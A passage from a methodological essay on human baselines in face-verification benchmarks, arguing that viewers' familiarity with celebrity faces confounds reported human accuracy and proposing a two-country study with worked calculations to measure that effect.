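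| Labeled Faces in the Wild, 2009 | People in the news | Mechanical Turk workers | Not asked | Random | Ten ratings averaged | None at the time; Learned-Miller and colleagues later called it an "unfair advantage" |
| YouTube Faces, 2014: Best-Rowden and colleagues | The same list of names, on video | Workers in the United States and India | Inferred from country | Random, in the standard test | Separate results for each country | "Possibly" why Americans did better |
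| MegaFace, 2015: Miller and colleagues | 50 very popular and 50 less popular celebrities | Mechanical Turk workers | Inferred from search results | Random strangers | Three workers' votes | People do better on more popular celebrities |
| IJB-A, 2016: Blanton and colleagues | 500 people from around the world | Workers in the United States and India | Not reported | Same sex, similar skin tone | Ten ratings averaged | None |
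| Celebrities from two collections, 2021: Dooley and colleagues | Celebrities | 545 US residents | Not analysed | Same gender and skin type | Individual | None |
| Harder variants of Labeled Faces in the Wild, 2023: Knoche and Rigoll | People in the news | 60 volunteers | Not recorded | Spread over programs' levels of certainty | Individual | A possible limit on how far the results apply |

The two most recent studies scored viewers individually and used harder mismatch pairs. Both changes make familiarity easier to study, but only if researchers also find out which faces each viewer already knew.

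### One total, many possible effects

When a viewer knows some of the faces in a test, the total score is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = share known × accuracy on known faces + share unknown × accuracy on unknown faces

Suppose that viewers answering alone average 97.5% on some test, and get 99% on the faces they know. If they know 40% of the faces, their accuracy on the rest must be 96.5%:

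0.975 = 0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.965

Knowing a face then adds only 2.5 percentage points. But if they know 90% of the faces, their accuracy on the rest is 84%, and knowing a face adds 15 points:

0.975 = 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.84

The total is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which is true. A small change in the accuracy on known faces would also change the second result a lot. If viewers got 98% of those faces right instead of 99%, their accuracy on unknown faces would be 93%, and the effect of familiarity would shrink from 15 percentage points to 5.

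Finding out what share of the faces viewers know would not settle the effect of familiarity either. Viewers who knew 40% of the faces and scored 97.5% overall could have scored 99% on known faces and 96.5% on unknown ones, or 97.5% on both. Researchers need to score each viewer's answers separately for known and unknown faces, or compare groups of viewers who know different shares of the same faces.

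The effect of familiarity in a benchmark study can be estimated from the laboratory finding that people make roughly half as many errors on known faces, but the estimate is not new evidence because it assumes a ratio from other tests. Participants in Dooley and colleagues' study were wrong on 21.1% of pairs. If they knew 30% of the people and the laboratory ratio held, they would have been right on about 88% of pairs with known faces and 75% with unknown ones. If they knew 70%, the figures would be 84% and 68%. The estimated effect is then between 12 and 16 percentage points, a fairly narrow range only because the ratio is assumed.

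The same problem affects comparisons between groups of faces. Participants got 80.9% on lighter-skinned celebrities and 76.7% on darker-skinned ones, which the researchers interpret as bias. If knowing a face adds 12 points to accuracy, familiarity could explain the whole gap, provided the share of celebrities participants knew was 35 percentage points higher for the lighter-skinned group. A smaller difference could explain part of it. Labeled Faces in the Wild has few dark-skinned people, so the researchers took more from CelebA, and Americans may not know the people in the two collections equally well. Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the researchers' own programs were also slightly less accurate on darker-skinned faces and had not seen any of the test celebrities in training.

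### How averaging hides the difference

Suppose again that viewers get 99% on faces they know and 84% on faces they don't. If ten of them vote and their mistakes are independent, the group will get almost 100% on faces that everyone knows and about 99.2% on faces that nobody knows. The gap shrinks from 15 points to less than one. Real viewers share many of their mistakes, which would preserve more of the gap, but a crowd score would still understate how much familiarity helps one person.

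Averaging also blurs the line between known and unknown faces. If each worker knows 20% of the people in a test, and which people they know is independent, the chance that at least one of ten workers knows a given person is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The true chance would be lower, because workers tend to know the same famous people. Even so, many faces unknown to most workers would be known to at least one of them.

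One worker who knows the person pictured can sometimes make the group's answer correct, because people who are sure have more influence on an average rating. If researchers had asked the workers whom they knew, they could still use the individual ratings to measure how much familiarity helped, but they could not measure it from the average alone.

### Published guidance on human baselines

Papers in other areas often report human baselines poorly too. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers introducing tests in which programs answer questions about pictures. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a score without saying how many people took part.

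The researchers then tested people on 960 such questions. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 programs beat people under the harder condition, but only six did under the easier one. Whether a program "surpasses humans" can therefore depend on how the people were tested, which most papers don't report.

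Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, deal more directly with what people already know. They warn that past experience can inflate human scores, and recommend that researchers list the advantages people bring to a task and control for those they do not want to measure. They also advise giving people and programs equivalent trials, running a pilot, and reporting how much participants differ. Their own experiment tested how people learn a category from a single example, using computer-generated objects that participants could not have seen before. Using only strangers' faces would similarly remove the effect of familiarity from a face-matching test, but the test could not then measure that effect.

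Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, a report should give the number and qualifications of the human participants, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

Following this advice would have made the face studies easier to interpret, but it would not have separated known from unknown faces, because familiarity depends on both the viewer and the face. Even a full description of the qualifications and recruitment of the 414 workers in the IJB-A study would not show which of them knew Shinzo Abe's face.

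### A study that could measure the effect

To settle the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to record which faces each viewer already knew and ensure that known and unknown faces were otherwise alike. Psychologists have already used most of the necessary methods, but usually with few faces. For example, 100 viewers in each of two countries could judge pairs based on 80 celebrities, 40 from each country.

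The researchers should ask viewers which celebrities they knew after the matching task, as both Robertson and colleagues and Jenkins and Kerr did, because a list of names beforehand would tell viewers whom to expect. But viewers asked afterward may think they already knew a face that they first saw in the test. Showing a new photograph of each person and asking who it is would help. So would including a few people whom nobody could know, to measure how often viewers claim to know a stranger. Knoche and Rigoll's volunteers spent an average of 10.7 seconds on each pair, so 80 pairs would take about 14 minutes, and a five-second check for each celebrity would add about seven.

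If viewers from two countries all judge celebrities from both, each face is known to many viewers and unknown to many others, as in the experiment with British and Australian celebrities. Foreign celebrities are also better than ordinary strangers as the unfamiliar faces. *False Memories of Familiar Faces* used European actors so that the familiar and unfamiliar faces would not differ in celebrity status, attractiveness or memorability.

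It is hard to find enough celebrities who are well known in one country and little known in another. Balas and colleagues started with 12 British celebrities, and only seven were both well known in Britain and little known in the United States. At that rate, researchers would have to screen nearly 70 British celebrities to find 40, and the biggest stars would be too widely known to include. *The Role of Familiarity for Representations in Norm-Based Face Space* reports that the researchers wanted to check their pictures with viewers who did not know a set of internationally famous people, but could not find any such viewers. Instead, they tested people in Austria who knew both sets of celebrities. A two-country study would therefore measure the effect of familiarity for moderately famous people, and knowing a president's face might help more.

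The two countries' populations should also look broadly similar, to limit the other-race effect. In Dooley and colleagues' survey, people were only about 1% more accurate on pairs that matched their own skin type, so the effect may be small, but it could still inflate the apparent benefit of familiarity.

If the two people in a mismatch pair look very different, viewers will answer correctly whether they know them or not, so familiarity cannot improve their accuracy. *A simple behavioral evaluation test of human face identity recognition* matched the two people by sex, fame, age, hair colour and hairstyle. For the new study, it would be simpler to pair each celebrity with someone who is not famous, so that a viewer could know at most one of the two. Whoever picks the look-alikes should not know the celebrities, because a resemblance that fools someone who doesn't know the face may not fool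 someone who does.

Finding look-alikes is slow, and scores on look-alike pairs would not show how well people match ordinary pairs. If the pairs are so hard that viewers are close to guessing even on known faces, the test will again fail to show the effect of familiarity, so the researchers would need a pilot study to find pairs of medium difficulty.

A viewer may remember a well-known photograph without being any better at recognising the face in a new one. New portraits would solve this, but celebrities are harder to recruit than students. Little-seen pictures, such as amateur photographs or stills from old local broadcasts, are more realistic choices, though researchers would have to check who is in them and get permission to use them. Published collections also need a lot of checking. Dooley and colleagues found the same picture repeated with different crops, several pictures of one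 person from the same event, and two actresses, Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones, under one name. After checking the labels by hand, they had 7,447 usable photographs.

Dooley and colleagues left the surroundings in the pictures but dropped 31 of their 936 verification questions because clothes or backgrounds gave the answer away. This keeps the pictures natural, but the researchers have to notice every clue, so cropping out clothes and backgrounds is safer. A very tight crop would also remove the hair and the outline of the head, which people normally use to recognise someone, so it might change how much familiarity helps. A reasonable compromise is to keep the whole head and remove everything else.

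The researchers should calculate each viewer's true and false accept rates separately for known and unknown people, and only then average across viewers. Individual scores are noisier than a crowd's, and careless answers affect them more. Dooley and colleagues used very easy pairs, such as two identical pictures, as attention checks, and dropped anyone who finished the survey in under four minutes. Neither rule removes people merely because they are bad at matching faces.

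Scores also vary with how viewers are recruited. Popovic, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Normative face recognition ability test scores vary across online participant pools*, found that people recruited on Mechanical Turk scored about 10 percentage points lower on three standard face tests than university students or people recruited through Prolific, another website. The researchers should therefore recruit in the same way in both countries. Comparing Mechanical Turk workers' scores on celebrities with students' scores on strangers would also be unreliable, since the workers' lower scores could hide an advantage from familiarity.

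A different set of celebrities could change the result, just as a different set of viewers could, but researchers often plan only for differences between viewers. Searston and Carragher calculated that 90 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting accuracy slightly above guessing, with 40 pairs for each level of familiarity. They allowed for differences between participants but not between faces.

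Suppose that the benefit of knowing a face varies with a standard deviation of 15 points between celebrities and 10 points between viewers. These numbers are invented. With 80 celebrities and 200 viewers, and leaving out the smaller chance variation in single answers, the standard error of the average benefit is

√(15² / 80 + 10² / 200) ≈ 1.82 points

With 80 celebrities, the standard error would be 1.82 points, small enough to easily distinguish a benefit of 15 points from one of 2.5. Doubling the number of celebrities would lower it to 1.38 points, while doubling the number of viewers would lower it only to 1.75. Paying 200 viewers for 25 minutes at $15 an hour, roughly the rate that Cowley and colleagues paid, would cost $1,250 before fees. But most of the effort would go into finding celebrities, look-alikes and photographs.
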